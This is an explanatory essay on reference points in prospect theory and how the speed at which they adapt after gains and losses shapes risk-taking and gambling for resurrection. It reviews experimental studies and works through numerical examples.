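# Reference points and the appetite for long shots: how the level an agent measures itself against, and how fast it moves, governs risk-taking after losses

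## Why an agent below its reference point may want a long shot

A reference point is the level against which an agent (a person, a firm, or a program that makes choices) counts an outcome as a gain or a loss. Someone who now earns 2,900 a month probably sees a loss of 100 if they earned 3,000 last year, but a gain of 400 if they earned 2,500. Economists and psychologists use reference points to explain behaviour that looks odd if people care only about how much they end up with. For example, a person who has lost money may take a bad bet to win it back, even though they would have refused the same bet the day before. How strongly they are drawn to such bets, and for how long, depends on where the reference point is and how quickly it falls after a loss. This also matters to engineers writing a reward function, the rule that scores what a learning program achieves, because they can build a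 reference point into it.

Expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, has no reference point. The agent assigns a utility to each possible amount of final wealth, multiplies each utility by its probability, and picks the option with the highest sum. It doesn't matter how the agent came by that wealth. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz suggested that people instead attach utility to gains and losses measured from their present wealth. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1979) then built a full model of choice on gains and losses in *Prospect Theory*.

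O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2018), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, describe one of the pairs of questions behind that model. In the first question, you receive 1,000 and then choose between another 500 for sure and an even chance of another 1,000. In the second, you receive 2,000 and then choose between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both questions offer a choice between ending up with 1,500 for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. Most people took the sure thing in the first and the gamble in the second. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people ignore the money they have already received and judge only what comes next, as a gain or a loss.

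### The value function

The value function turns a gain or loss, measured from the reference point, into felt or assigned value. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave it its best-known form. Write x for an outcome, r for the reference point and z = x − r for the gain or loss. Then

v(z) = z^0.88 if z is zero or more

v(z) = −2.25 × (−z)^0.88 if z is below zero

and the value of a gamble is the sum of v over its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

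The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion, meaning that a loss lowers value by more than an equal gain raises it. A gain of 40 is worth 25.7, while a loss of 40 is worth −57.8. The exponent of 0.88 represents diminishing sensitivity, meaning that each further unit of gain or loss matters less the farther it lies from the reference point. Losing a first 40 lowers value by 57.8, and losing a second 40 lowers it by another 48.6. The curve is therefore convex below the reference point, falling steeply at first and then flattening, and this stretch is called the convex loss region.

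The 0.88 and the 2.25 are medians from only 25 graduate students, whom Tversky and Kahneman recruited from Berkeley and Stanford for three one-hour sessions each. A computer showed a gamble beside seven sure amounts, and the student said which amounts beat the gamble. A second, finer set of amounts then narrowed the answer to a single sum the student thought as good as the gamble. Everyone got a flat $25 regardless of their choices, which Tversky and Kahneman justified by saying that paid and unpaid subjects had behaved much alike in earlier work.

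Brown, Imai and colleagues later pooled 607 estimates of loss aversion from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95 percent interval from 1.820 to 2.102, so the 1992 estimate of 2.25 looks a little high. *Meta-Analysis of Prospect Theory Parameters*, by Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, pooled 812 estimates of the other parameters from 166 papers, and the average pattern agrees with diminishing sensitivity. The 1992 figures remain a convenient standard as long as no important conclusion depends on their exact values.

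### Which part of the function makes a gambler

In the formula, loss aversion does not explain the loser's taste for risk, though it may seem that people gamble because losses hurt and they want to escape them.

Suppose an agent must choose between a sure loss of 50 and an even chance of losing 100 or nothing. The sure loss has a value of −70.4. The coin toss has a value of half of −129.5, or −64.7, so the agent tosses the coin. Without the loss weight of 2.25, the values are −31.3 and −28.8, and the agent still tosses the coin. When every outcome lies at or below the reference point, the loss weight multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels. The agent gambles because the value curve flattens as losses grow. The second 50 of a loss of 100 hurts less than the first, so doubling the loss less than doubles the pain, while halving its probability halves the expected pain.

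Loss aversion matters only when a gamble has outcomes on both sides of the reference point, and there it makes the agent more cautious. O'Donoghue and Sprenger make the same distinction, and the Berkeley and Stanford students' choices fit it. The median student thought an even chance of losing $100 was as bad as a sure loss of $42, so he would have gambled rather than pay $50 to avoid the risk. Yet the same students wanted a possible win of about $202 before they would accept an even chance of losing $100. So an agent can seek risk when all the outcomes are below the reference point and avoid it when they fall on both sides, even if the sums are similar.

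### An agent that had 100, then 140, and now has 60

A small example shows the effect of the reference point. An agent starts with 100, rises to 140 and then falls to 60. It can then take one of two gambles, or neither.

Gamble A adds 40 with probability 0.10 and takes away 5 otherwise. Its average result is a loss of 0.5.

Gamble B adds 80 with probability 0.05 and takes away 4.5 otherwise. Its average result is a loss of 0.275.

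Both are long shots, meaning gambles with a small chance of a large gain and a large chance of a smaller loss. They lose money on average, so an agent that cared only about the average would turn them down whatever its earlier gains or losses. An agent that takes one anyway for the chance to get back to its reference point is gambling for resurrection.

Here is what the 1992 formula gives for three possible reference points. The agent has 60 in every row.

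| Reference point | Keep 60 | Gamble A | Gamble B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | −5.78 | −5.67 | neither |
| 100 | −57.81 | −57.71 | −59.04 | A |
| 140 | −106.39 | −106.78 | −106.06 | B |

An agent whose reference point is 60 turns down A, because loss aversion makes the probable small loss outweigh the improbable gain. If its reference point is 100, winning 40 from A would bring it exactly back to that level. Winning is worth 57.81 to the agent and happens one time in ten. Losing, which happens nine times in ten, takes it from 40 below the reference point to 45 below, where the value curve is flatter, so the loss subtracts only 6.31. Weighted by these probabilities, the gamble comes out ahead by a tenth of a point.

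The agent rejects B at 100 because half of B's prize lies above the reference point, where loss aversion no longer adds to its value. B's prize of 80 is twice A's and its probability is half of A's, but the first 40 of that prize is worth 57.8 to the agent and the second 40 only 25.7. Without loss aversion (a loss weight of 1 instead of 2.25), the agent would accept B at 100, and it would still do so at weights up to about 1.15.

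With the reference point at 140, the ranking reverses. A's prize would bring the agent only from 80 below to 40 below, which is worth 48.6. B's prize covers the whole distance and is worth 106.4, more than twice as much, which outweighs its having half the probability. The curve is steepest just below the reference point, so a prize that stops short misses the most valuable units, and any units beyond the reference point are worth much less to the agent.

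So a higher reference point makes the agent want a longer shot, one with a prize just big enough to reach that point. B's smaller average loss doesn't explain this. If losing B took away 4.74 instead of 4.5, B's average would be −0.5, the same as A's, and the agent measuring from 140 would still accept it (−106.32 against −106.39).

The choices in the table depend on thin margins and deserve some suspicion. The agent at 100 accepts A only if its exponent is below about 0.894, and 0.88 is just under that. The agent at 140 accepts B if its exponent is below about 0.937. An agent with an exponent above about 0.937 would refuse both bets, and one with an exponent of 1 (no curvature) would always refuse a bet that loses on average and cannot take it past its reference point. The loss weight matters less here. Replacing 2.25 with the 1.955 of Brown and colleagues changes none of the choices.

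### A separate reason to like long shots

The table counts a 5 percent chance as 5 percent, but people often give such a chance more weight. The median student in the 1992 experiment valued a 5 percent chance of $100 at $14, nearly three times its average payoff. Tversky and Kahneman also cite an experiment by Kachelmeier and Shehata in which students in Beijing valued a 5 percent bet at about three times its average payoff, in a high-stakes condition where they earned about three times their normal monthly income in a session. Tversky and Kahneman therefore gave their model a second component, a weighting function that replaces each probability with a decision weight. With their median estimates, a 5 percent chance of a gain counts like 13 percent and a 10 percent chance like 19 percent.

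Probability weighting can make a long shot attractive to someone who has lost nothing. Hu, Obłój and Zhou (2021, *When to Quit Gambling, if You Must!*) study a casino visitor whose reference point is the money he walked in with. The bets are fair coin tosses, but by planning when to stop he can turn a series of them into a small chance of a large win. Because he weights probabilities, that chance can appeal to him before he has placed a bet.

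Probability weighting also strengthens risk-taking among losses, and in people it may contribute more than the curvature of the value function does. A risk-neutral agent finds a sure loss of 100 as bad as a 50 percent chance of losing 200. For an agent with the 0.88 exponent and no weighting, the equivalent chance is 54 percent. In Tversky and Kahneman's fitted model, which includes weighting, it is 64 percent. Curvature therefore accounts for four of the fourteen points of difference, and weighting for the other ten.

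With the weights included, the agent in the example is far more willing to gamble. Measuring from 100, it now prefers A to keeping its 60 by eight points, up from a tenth of a point, and would take B if A were not available. Measuring from 140, it would take either gamble. It still prefers A to B at 100 and B to A at 140. At 60 it still refuses both, though it refuses B by only one point.

Leaving out probability weights understates how readily people gamble when they are behind, but it makes the effect of the reference point easier to see. O'Donoghue and Sprenger keep the two separate for most of their survey for much the same reason. Weighting also complicates the analysis because it can make an agent abandon its own plan halfway through a series of bets. In a program, the two are separate design choices, since a reward function can be convex over losses without distorting any probabilities.

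### Where the reference point might be

Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1979 that someone who has not "made peace with his losses" is likely to accept gambles he would otherwise find unacceptable. In the example, that person holds 60 but still measures from 100 or 140. Making peace would mean measuring from 60, and from there both bets are plainly bad.

But what decides where a person measures from? In simple laboratory gambles Kahneman and Tversky took the answer to be current assets, and they allowed that in other situations it could be an expectation or an aspiration. The main candidates are these:

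- The status quo: what the agent has now, here 60.
- An earlier status quo: what the agent had before its latest gains or losses, for instance the 100 it started with or the 140 it had before the fall.
- An expectation: what the agent recently believed it would get, which would be 100 if it had thought it would come out even.
- The high-water mark: the highest level reached so far, here 140, which leaves the agent in a drawdown of 80.
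- An aspiration level: a target the agent wants to reach, possibly above anything it has ever had.

The theory does not specify which reference point to use. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2020), in *Searching for the Reference Point*, trace this gap to Markowitz, who wanted to measure from "customary wealth" but admitted that he had no formula for it when it differed from present wealth. They reasonably object that this freedom makes the theories impossible to test rigorously. In the example, an observer who can pick the reference point after the fact can explain an agent that refuses both gambles, one that takes only A, or one that takes only B.

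Predicting whether an agent will gamble after a loss requires knowing how fast its reference point moves as well as which reference point it uses. If an agent measures from the status quo and updates at once, its reference point becomes 60 as soon as it has 60, so it has no loss to recover by gambling. If it takes a month to get used to having 60, it spends that month below its reference point, and during that time someone may offer it a long shot about large enough to bring it back.

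## How fast the reference point moves after gains and after losses

An investor who buys a share at $30 and sees it fall to $20 can use either price as a reference point. Suppose the share is equally likely to rise or fall by $5 next. If the reference point is $20, the investor faces an even chance of gaining or losing $5, and loss aversion favors selling. If it is still $30, both outcomes are losses, and the investor prefers to hold because the value function is convex over losses. *Reference Point Adaptation* (Arkes, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2007) uses this example to show that an investor's next move depends on how far the reference point has followed the price.

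The $20 is the status quo and the $30 an earlier status quo. A simple rule joins them and covers everything in between:

new reference point = old reference point + θ × (current outcome − old reference point)

The adaptation rate θ is the share of the gap between the reference point and the current outcome that closes in one step. If θ = 1, the reference point moves all the way to the current outcome, so the agent always measures from the status quo. If θ = 0, the reference point doesn't move, and the agent keeps measuring from the earlier status quo. θ can also take one value when the current outcome is above the old reference point and another when it is below.

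If we ignore its time at 140 for now, the agent that had 100 and now has 60 lowers its reference point to 80 when θ = 0.5. The 1992 value function then gives −31.4 for keeping 60 and −33.0 for gamble A, the one-in-ten chance of winning 40, so the agent refuses A. It accepted A when it measured from 100, but by such a thin margin that it refuses once θ passes about 0.05.

That changes if the agent also overweights small probabilities, as people tend to. With the 1992 probability weights, an agent measuring from 80 prefers A by more than four points. It keeps accepting either A or gamble B, the longer shot, until its reference point falls to about 61. So partial adaptation to a loss may not be enough to stop people from gambling.

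### Asking which price would feel the same

Arkes and colleagues measured θ by asking finance students at Ohio State University to imagine that they had bought a share at $30 two months ago and were delighted to learn last month that it had risen to $36. The students then named the price at which the share would have to trade today to make them just as happy. Another group read that the share had fallen to $24 and named the price that would make them just as sad.

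If the value function keeps its shape, equal happiness means an equal distance from the reference point. Someone who still measured from $30 would answer $36, and someone who had fully adapted to $36 would answer $42. The 138 students in the first group averaged $40.24, so their reference point had risen by $4.24 of the $6 gain. The 141 in the second group averaged $21.49, so theirs had fallen by $2.51 of the $6 loss. Dividing by 6 gives a θ of 0.71 after a gain and 0.42 after a loss. The gap also appeared, with rates of 0.64 and 0.26, in two much smaller groups of 22 and 25 students who imagined owning one winning share and one losing share.

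When the reference point moves at different rates after gains and losses, the agent's whole history matters. With the Ohio State figures, an agent that falls straight from 100 to 60 ends up with a reference point of 83. If the agent first rises to 140, its reference point moves up to 128, and the fall to 60 then brings it down only to 99.7. The agent is now about 40 below its reference point and accepts gamble A. A brief success before the fall therefore leaves it keener to gamble than a direct fall to 60 would have.

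Reading these answers in dollars, however, can make adaptation to losses look slower than it is. A rise from $30 to $36 is 20 percent, and someone who has fully adapted to $36 and wants another 20 percent will answer $43.20. After a 20 percent fall to $24, the corresponding answer is $19.20. Measured in dollars, that person has shifted by $7.20 after the gain and only $4.80 after the loss, despite adapting fully to both. If the Ohio State students were matching percentages, their average answers imply reference points of $33.53 and $26.86, and the rates become 0.59 and 0.52, which removes most of the asymmetry. I doubt that every student thought in percentages, but some probably did, since people usually hear about share prices that way.

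### Inferring the reference point from the price of a gamble

Arkes and colleagues also ran a real-money version with 100 undergraduates at Ohio State and DePaul University. Each student held a share bought at $20 that had since moved to $26 or $14. A coin toss would then move it up or down by $4. Before the toss, the student named the lowest price at which they would sell, and the experimenter drew a buying price at random from between the two possible outcomes. If the drawn price was at least as high as the student's, they sold at the drawn price. Otherwise they kept the share and took the toss. A student did best by naming what keeping the share through the toss was worth to them, because their price affected whether they sold but not the price they received.

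Arkes and colleagues then found the reference point at which the named price and the coin toss would be equally valuable under the 1992 value function. On average, it had moved $5.75 after the gain and $5.13 after the loss, or rates of 0.96 and 0.86. The difference is statistically significant, but both rates are much higher than in the questionnaire. An agent whose reference point moved this fast would soon have little of its loss left to win back.

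These numbers depend heavily on the assumed value function. With the usual exponent of 0.88, many of the named prices fit no reference point, so Arkes and colleagues used 0.2, which gives an extremely bent curve. The equation can also have two solutions. With the exponent of 0.2, a student who has not adapted to the loss at all and still measures from $20 should ask $15.23 for the losing share. But a reference point of $15.24 produces the same asking price and implies that the student has adapted by nearly 80 percent, so we cannot tell from the price which is true. The published averages lie near the current price, as they would if the calculation had settled on the solution nearer to it. I therefore put less weight on the size of these rates than on the size of the questionnaire's, even though money was at stake here.

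### China, Korea and the United States

The same team repeated both procedures in three countries in *A Cross-Cultural Study of Reference Point Adaptation* (Arkes, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2008). They gave the questionnaire to 81 students in Florida, 89 in Nanjing and 81 in Seoul. They found no statistical difference in risk-taking between the Chinese and Korean students and pooled the two groups. The Americans' reference points shifted by $3.63 after the gain and $2.56 after the loss, and the Asian students' by $6.15 and $4.21. Both the Americans and the Asian students seemed to adapt faster to gains, and the Asian students adapted more to both gains and losses.

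The percentage problem is more serious here. If students were matching percentages, the American rates become 0.50 after a gain and 0.53 after a loss, and the Asian rates become 0.85 and 0.88. The asymmetry between gains and losses then disappears in both groups, but the difference between the groups remains.

In the paid experiment, with 386 students, the reference point shifted by $6.62 for Americans and $6.65 for Asians after a gain, and by $4.92 and $5.54 after a loss. The shifts after gains exceed the $6 gain, which would mean that the reference point had moved past the current price. People may expect further gains, but a value function that doesn't fit might also produce this result. The exponent this time was 0.5. The team had estimated exponents of 0.84 for Americans and 0.97 for Asians in separate questions, but with those values they could solve for a reference point in only 20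 to 30 percent of cases. They recalculated the results for exponents from 0.2 to 0.9 and a range of loss weights, and adaptation was faster after gains in every combination. The finding therefore doesn't depend on which exponent in that range is used, but the problem of two solutions remains.

Since the same four researchers ran both studies with the same methods, the second is weaker support than an independent replication would be.

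### Asking for the neutral price after a whole series

An investor may remember several of a share's past prices. In *Reference Point Formation over Time*, Baucells, Weber and Welfens (2007) showed 55 students at the University of Mannheim 63 price charts each. The students were to imagine buying the share at the first price and then going on holiday, where they could watch the price but not trade. They then clicked on the price in the chart at which selling tomorrow would leave them neither happy nor unhappy.

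Baucells and colleagues drew the charts in pairs that differed in only one feature, such as the first or highest price. In one pair, the current, highest, lowest and average prices were identical, but one share had cost €250 and the other €150. The average neutral prices were €235 and €182. In a regression across all the charts, the purchase price had a weight of 0.47, the average price 0.30, the current price 0.24 and the highest price 0.06. The lowest price had a slightly negative weight.

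Here too, the neutral price shifted somewhat more after a temporary gain than after a temporary loss. When a share went from €200 to €250 and back, its neutral price was €6.11 higher than that of a share that had stayed at €200. When it went to €150 and back, its neutral price was €4.15 lower. Both shifts are small compared with the €50 price moves.

The weight on the purchase price doesn't fit the θ rule very well. Under a constant θ, old prices fade by the same proportion at every step. In Baucells and colleagues' example of their own formula, a share bought at €100 falls to €90 and the reference point drops to €96.23, which is a θ of 0.38. At that rate, the purchase price would keep about 9 percent of the weight in a chart of six prices and 1 percent in a chart of ten. The students gave it about 47 percent. Their reference points seem to have followed the market while still depending heavily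 on the price they paid. An agent like that could remain below its reference point long after the gap would have nearly closed under the θ rule.

The students also differed widely from one another, so a single average θ describes few of them. When each student's answers were fitted with a separate regression, 16 of the 55 put a weight of about 0.80 on the purchase price, while eight put 0.60 on the current price and hardly any on the purchase price. Another 30 combined both prices with the average price.

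Riley, Summers and Duxbury (2020), in *Capital Gains Overhang with a Dynamic Reference Point*, asked a similar question of 169 Americans who reported some trading experience, using 30 charts of real share prices covering six months to five years. One formula that fits the answers gives a weight of 0.33 to the purchase price, 0.29 to the highest price, 0.14 to the lowest and 0.23 to the latest. Another gives 0.43 to the purchase price, 0.45 to the highest price of the past year, 0.11 to the lowest of the past year and no weight to the latest price. Both explain 84 percent of the variation. These prices move together in real charts, so we can't tell from these data which formula is right. This may also partly explain the large weight on past highs, which the Mannheim charts did not produce.

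Riley and colleagues then applied the weights to American share prices from 1963 to 2016. For each share, they estimated how far the price stood above or below the average owner's reference point, using trading volume to estimate when the current owners had bought. Earlier work had found that shares whose owners have paper gains tend to do better over the following month. Their measure predicted both returns and trading volume better with either set of experimental weights than with the purchase price alone. This is encouraging because it connects the experimental answers to real markets. But prices near their yearly high may predict returns for other reasons, and owners' reference points cannot be observed directly in market prices.

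### Where each estimate leaves the agent

The table applies these results to the agent that had 100, then 140, and now has 60. It treats every change as one step and assumes that the results for changes of a few dollars also hold for larger ones. The Mannheim row uses the formula that Baucells and colleagues fitted to all their charts.

| Measurement | θ after a gain | θ after a loss | Reference point now |
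|---|---|---|---|
| Matching feelings, Ohio State | 0.71 | 0.42 | 100 |
| Matching feelings, Florida | 0.61 | 0.43 | 97 |
| Matching feelings, China and Korea | 1.03 | 0.70 | 84 |
| Paid gambles, first US study | 0.96 | 0.86 | 71 |
| Paid gambles, US students in the three-country study | 1.10 | 0.82 | 75 |
| Paid gambles, China and Korea | 1.11 | 0.92 | 66 |
| Neutral price, Mannheim | – | – | 90 |
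| Neutral price, US investors, overall high and low | – | – | 96 |
| Neutral price, US investors, past year's high and low | – | – | 113 |

In every row the agent is still below its reference point, by 6 to 53. If it weights probabilities as the 1992 model describes, it takes one of the two long shots in every row. If it doesn't distort probabilities, it accepts a gamble only in the first row, because the other reference points are too far from the level that A's prize would reach. So uncertainty about θ matters most for an agent that doesn't distort probabilities, which is the kind an engineer would normally build.

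### Why losses might take longer to sink in

Arkes and colleagues argue that people adapt more slowly to losses than to gains because doing so feels better. They use the idea of a mental account, a set of outcomes that a person judges by their total until they close the account. Moving the reference point closes part of the old account, so the person feels that part of the gain or loss separately.

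A share has fallen from $20 to $14 and will next be worth $18 or $10 on a coin toss. If the owner keeps the reference point at $20, the 1992 function gives an expected value of −10.6. Moving it to $14 is more painful, with a total of −13.0, because the owner feels the $6 loss in full and then faces another toss on the steep part of the curve. After a rise from $20 to $26, with the same $4 toss ahead, moving the reference point to $22 raises the total from 4.7 to 5.0, because two small gains are worth more than one large one. An owner who moves to $14 after the fall also gives up the hope of breaking even, since a later gain can cancel the loss only if the owner still measures from $20.

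I find the explanation plausible but not very well confirmed. Taken literally, it predicts no adaptation after the loss and a shift of $2 after the gain, but the students in the questionnaire shifted by $2.51 after the loss and $4.24 after the gain. Arkes and colleagues say that a sense of reality also pulls people toward the current price. That may be true, but they added it after the fact, and with it the explanation would fit any result in which the shift is larger after the gain. They measured lower loss aversion in their Chinese and Korean students, which could explain why those students adapted more, since accepting a loss hurts them less.

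Attention is another possible explanation for why the reference point moves faster after gains than after losses. Arkes and colleagues discuss a model by Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi in which investors look at their portfolios more often when the market is up, and looking speeds adaptation. This may well matter outside the laboratory, but it can't fully explain the difference, because the students in these experiments learned of gains and losses in exactly the same way.

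### From stated feelings to actual gambles

A student who says that selling at $27 would leave them feeling neutral may not take a bad bet to get back to $27, and a person could feel sad about a loss for years and still turn down every long shot. None of these four studies elicited a person's reference point and then offered the same person a long shot. The paid experiments come closest, since they used real valuations of a gamble, but they inferred the reference point by assuming that the theory was right.

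The wording of the question also matters. In a pretest, Baucells and colleagues asked students what selling price would be neither a gain nor a loss, and the students almost exclusively gave the purchase price. Later prices counted only when the question was about being happy or unhappy. Baucells and colleagues believe the first answer reflects bookkeeping and the second reflects feeling. They may be right, but it isn't obvious which of the two governs a person's decision to gamble.

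The questionnaires have participants imagine a month passing between one sentence and the next, and in Mannheim several days of prices appeared on the screen within seconds. A θ of 0.42 might therefore describe adjustment over a month of getting used to a loss or over a minute of imagining one, and a real investor would stay below the reference point for very different lengths of time in the two cases.

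## What changes when a loss is settled

A reference point that closes part of its gap with the current outcome at each step gets closer to that outcome but never quite reaches it. Some events, such as selling a losing share or paying a gambling debt and going home, seem to close the whole gap at once. They turn a paper loss (on a position still open) into a realized loss.

Economists explain the jump with mental accounts. A person opens an account when an episode begins, such as when they sit down at a card table. While the account is open, the reference point stays at its starting level, and the person judges the next gamble together with the earlier losses. When the account closes, the person stops counting the old loss and the reference point moves to the present level. With the 1992 value function, losing another 5 then lowers value by 9.3, compared with 6.3 for someone still counting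 an old loss of 40.

In the adaptation rule, θ is 0 while the account is open and 1 at the moment it closes. People probably fall between this and gradual adaptation, since the Ohio State students moved their reference points part of the way while imagining a share they had not sold. But if only closing the account moves the reference point, an agent can stay below it for years or for a minute, depending on when the account closes.

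For the agent that had 100, then 140, and now has 60, the choice depends on when it last closed its account:

| Last closed the account | Reference point | Choice at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| before the rise, at 100 | 100 | gamble A |
| at the peak, at 140 | 140 | gamble B |
| after the fall, at 60 | 60 | neither |

Settling after the fall removes the wish to gamble. Settling at the peak makes things worse, because the agent has banked the gain of 40 and now counts the whole fall of 80 as a loss. Without that settlement, the first 40 of the fall would only have erased a paper gain.

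### Handing over the money

Studies had long disagreed about how losses affect risk-taking. Langer and Weber, for example, found that people took more risk after losses, while Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues found that they took less. Imas (2016), in *The Realization Effect*, used new and existing data to argue that both can be right, because people take more risk after a paper loss and less after a realized one. He called this difference the realization effect.

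Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2020) repeated his first experiment with the same design in *Closing a mental account*. In their version, each participant received an envelope with €8 in cash and counted it. In each of four rounds, the participant could invest up to €2 in a bet on a die. The computer assigned a lucky number from 1 to 6, and the experimenter rolled a large die at the front of the room. If the lucky number came up, the participant got back seven times the amount invested, and otherwise lost it.

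The two groups differed only in when they settled their gains and losses. After the third round, participants in the realization group who had lost money took the amount they owed out of their envelopes and gave it to the experimenter, and those who had won received their winnings. The paper group saw the same running total on the screen but exchanged no money until the end. Everyone then made a fourth bet.

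Imas looked at the 53 people who had lost all three rounds. Those with paper losses raised their investment by 23 cents between the third and fourth rounds, while those who had handed over the money they lost cut theirs by 15 cents. The 38-cent gap is large for a bet with a $2 limit and very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01).

The 1992 value function predicts changes in the same direction. Suppose someone has lost €1 in each of three rounds. With the account open, a 50-cent stake has a one-in-six chance of winning €3, enough to cancel the loss. The bet has a value of −5.65, compared with −5.92 for stopping. With the account closed, the same bet has a value of −0.58 and stopping has a value of zero, so the person stops. The function is not a reliable guide to amounts, however, because it implies that nobody would invest in the first round, whereas participants invested nearly a euro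 on average.

### A smaller effect the second time

Merkle and colleagues recruited 203 people in Mannheim, enough for a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. They also reanalysed Imas's data for people who were ahead after three rounds, whom he had left out. The table gives the average change in investment between rounds three and four, in US cents for Imas and euro cents for the others. The last four rows come from two further experiments with different bets.

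| Experiment | Position after round 3 | People | Paper | Realized | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imas, one-in-six win | behind | 53 | +23 | −15 | 38 |
| Imas, one-in-six win | ahead | 24 | +47 | −8 | 55 |
| Mannheim, one-in-six win | behind | 115 | +4 | −12 | 16 |
| Mannheim, one-in-six win | ahead | 71 | +13 | −9 | 22 |
| Even chance of winning | behind | 37 | 0 | −8 | 8 |
| Even chance of winning | ahead | 57 | −11 | −8 | −3 |
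| Five-in-six win | behind | 70 | −4 | −9 | 5 |
| Five-in-six win | ahead | 134 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After losses, the Mannheim effect was 42 percent the size of Imas's and not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Imas's original estimate of 38 cents lies just outside the Mannheim 95 percent interval of −4 to 34 cents. The pooled estimate from both datasets is 24 cents and clearly significant, but it includes the original data, and the first published estimate of an effect tends to be too high.

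The rise in risk-taking after a paper loss, the result that matters most for gambling after losses, failed to replicate. It was only 4 cents, and its interval (−9 to 17) excludes the 23 cents that Imas found. The drop after a realized loss was about as large as in the original study. So the Mannheim participants who had paid for their losses became a little more cautious, but those who had not paid didn't chase theirs.

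Merkle and colleagues suggest this is because a sevenfold payout lets people break even without raising their stakes. Their figures support that explanation. The paper group's losers had put in €2.67 on average over three rounds, so a stake of about 45 cents in the fourth would have been enough to win it all back, and they were already investing 78 cents.

The effect after gains is more surprising, because diminishing sensitivity alone would make people who are ahead more cautious. Merkle and colleagues attribute it to a cushion. A person whose open account shows a gain can lose part of that gain without falling below the reference point, so loss aversion doesn't apply yet. Cashing out removes the cushion. In the fourth round, 11 of the 12 people who were ahead by €2 or less invested no more than they had won. The sample is very small, but the result is what the cushion explanation predicts.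 The effect on people who were ahead appears in both datasets and is 29 cents when the data are pooled.

### These were good bets

In these experiments, each €1 invested in the die returned about €1.17 on average, so investing was not gambling for resurrection. Someone who invested more after a paper loss was putting more money into a bet on which a risk-neutral person would stake the maximum allowed.

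The model that Merkle and colleagues use shows why the difference matters. It has loss aversion but no diminishing sensitivity. Losses count 2.25 times as much as gains (the 1992 weight), and value is linear on both sides of the reference point. If the account is closed, a €1 stake in the die is worth 1 − 1.875, or −0.875, so the person refuses. If the account is open and so far in the red that even a win would not clear it, a win only reduces the loss, so it too counts 2.25 times. The stake is then worth 2.25 × 0.167, or 0.375, and the person accepts.

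But the same person, measuring from 100, would still refuse gamble A, which loses money on average and can't take them past their reference point. A realization effect found with favourable dice therefore can't show that people with open losses will take unfavourable bets.

### Does the bet have to be a long shot?

In their two other experiments, Merkle and colleagues changed the odds but kept the average return the same. The original die bet is a long shot, or positively skewed. One new bet gave participants an even chance of getting back 2.33 times their stake, which makes it close to symmetric. The other gave them a five-in-six chance of getting back 1.4 times their stake, which makes it negatively skewed. The realization effect almost disappeared in both experiments, mainly because people no longer raised their investment while their accounts were open. Merkle and colleagues conclude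 that the effect requires positive skewness.

If this is right, settlement changes behaviour chiefly when the available bet is a long shot, which is when gambling for resurrection is most tempting. Gambles A and B are even more skewed than the die. An agent with a paper loss would be much less worrying if it could take only ordinary, roughly symmetric risks.

The evidence on losses is limited, however. Only 37 people were behind in the symmetric experiment, and the published figures imply a 95 percent interval for the difference of roughly −22 to 38 cents. For the 70 people behind in the negatively skewed experiment, the interval is about −23 to 33 cents. Both intervals contain the 16 cents from the die experiment, so these data don't show that the effect is smaller after losses. The stakes were also much closer to the limit. People who were behind had invested an average of €1.45 to €1.78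 of a possible €2 in the third round, which left little room to invest more.

The theory also doesn't clearly predict the result. In the straight-line model, a person with a large enough loss cares only about the average return, so they would be indifferent among the three bets, which all have the same average. Merkle and colleagues get their prediction by adding a wish to break even, which they acknowledge doesn't follow from the model. They add it because earlier work had found such a wish, and because people seem to get a burst of satisfaction when they close an account, which makes a bet that can turn the final total positive especially attractive. Overweighting small probabilities would also favour the die.

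One small piece of evidence suggests that participants were trying to break even. In the symmetric experiment, a participant could win at most €2.66 in the last round. People whose paper losses were larger than that, and who could no longer recover, cut their investment by 38 cents on average, while those who still could raised theirs by 11 cents. The two groups had only 22 people in total, and the difference is not significant. Still, it fits the earlier example, in which an agent wants a prize big enough to reach its reference point and has little use for a smaller one.

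### Betting within a visit and across visits

Slot machines are closer to real gambling for resurrection, because players lose on average and know, or could know, this. Flepp, Meier and Franck (2021), in *The effect of paper outcomes versus realized outcomes on subsequent risk-taking*, analysed the slot-machine records of individual casino customers. They treated gains and losses as paper outcomes during a visit and as realized once the customer left. In an earlier working paper, Meier, Flepp and colleagues (2020) explain that customers can still win back a loss until they leave the casino.

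Within a visit, customers took more risk after both losses and gains, and the increase was larger after larger outcomes. After a comparatively large loss on earlier visits, however, they took less risk than before. Realized gains and small realized losses made no difference.

The casino records support the laboratory result where the laboratory evidence is weakest. Customers raised their risk after paper losses even though the bets had a poor average return, whereas the Mannheim participants did not raise theirs even when the average return was good. But the customers chose when to leave and whether to return, so the records alone can't show that leaving made them cautious. Those who keep playing after a large loss may be the ones who like risk most, and those who never come back after one leave no later visit to compare. A general tendency to bet more as the evening goes on could also explain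 part of the rise within a visit, though it less easily explains why the rise is larger after larger outcomes.

### What counts as closing an account

Physically handing over cash seems to close the account on a loss. Learning the size of the loss doesn't seem to be enough, since both groups in the die experiment saw the same total on their screens. Online, where nobody can hand over cash, Imas had asked participants to type the word "closed" to transfer money between accounts. Merkle and colleagues obtained the realization effect when they copied that procedure exactly, but the effect proved fragile when they made modest changes to the design. Whether people then took more or less risk depended on how the instructions connected the last round to the first three. On a conference poster about the same project, Merkle and colleagues made the stronger claim that they observed the effect reliably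 only with a physical transfer of money. The form of the money may also matter. In a similar experiment with cash, tokens and electronic coins, Stivers, Tsang and colleagues (2020), in *Behavior When the Chips Are Down*, found that people took different risks when the medium felt less like money.

A related question is whether people separate one bet from the next when they see results or when they can act on them. People often take too little risk when they check their investments frequently. Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2025), in *Decision Flexibility, Not Information Feedback, Explains Myopic Loss Aversion*, varied how often people received news separately from how often they could revise their decisions, and found that the low risk-taking came mainly from frequent chances to revise. They did not test the realization effect, but their result agrees with the die experiment in that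 news alone had little influence.

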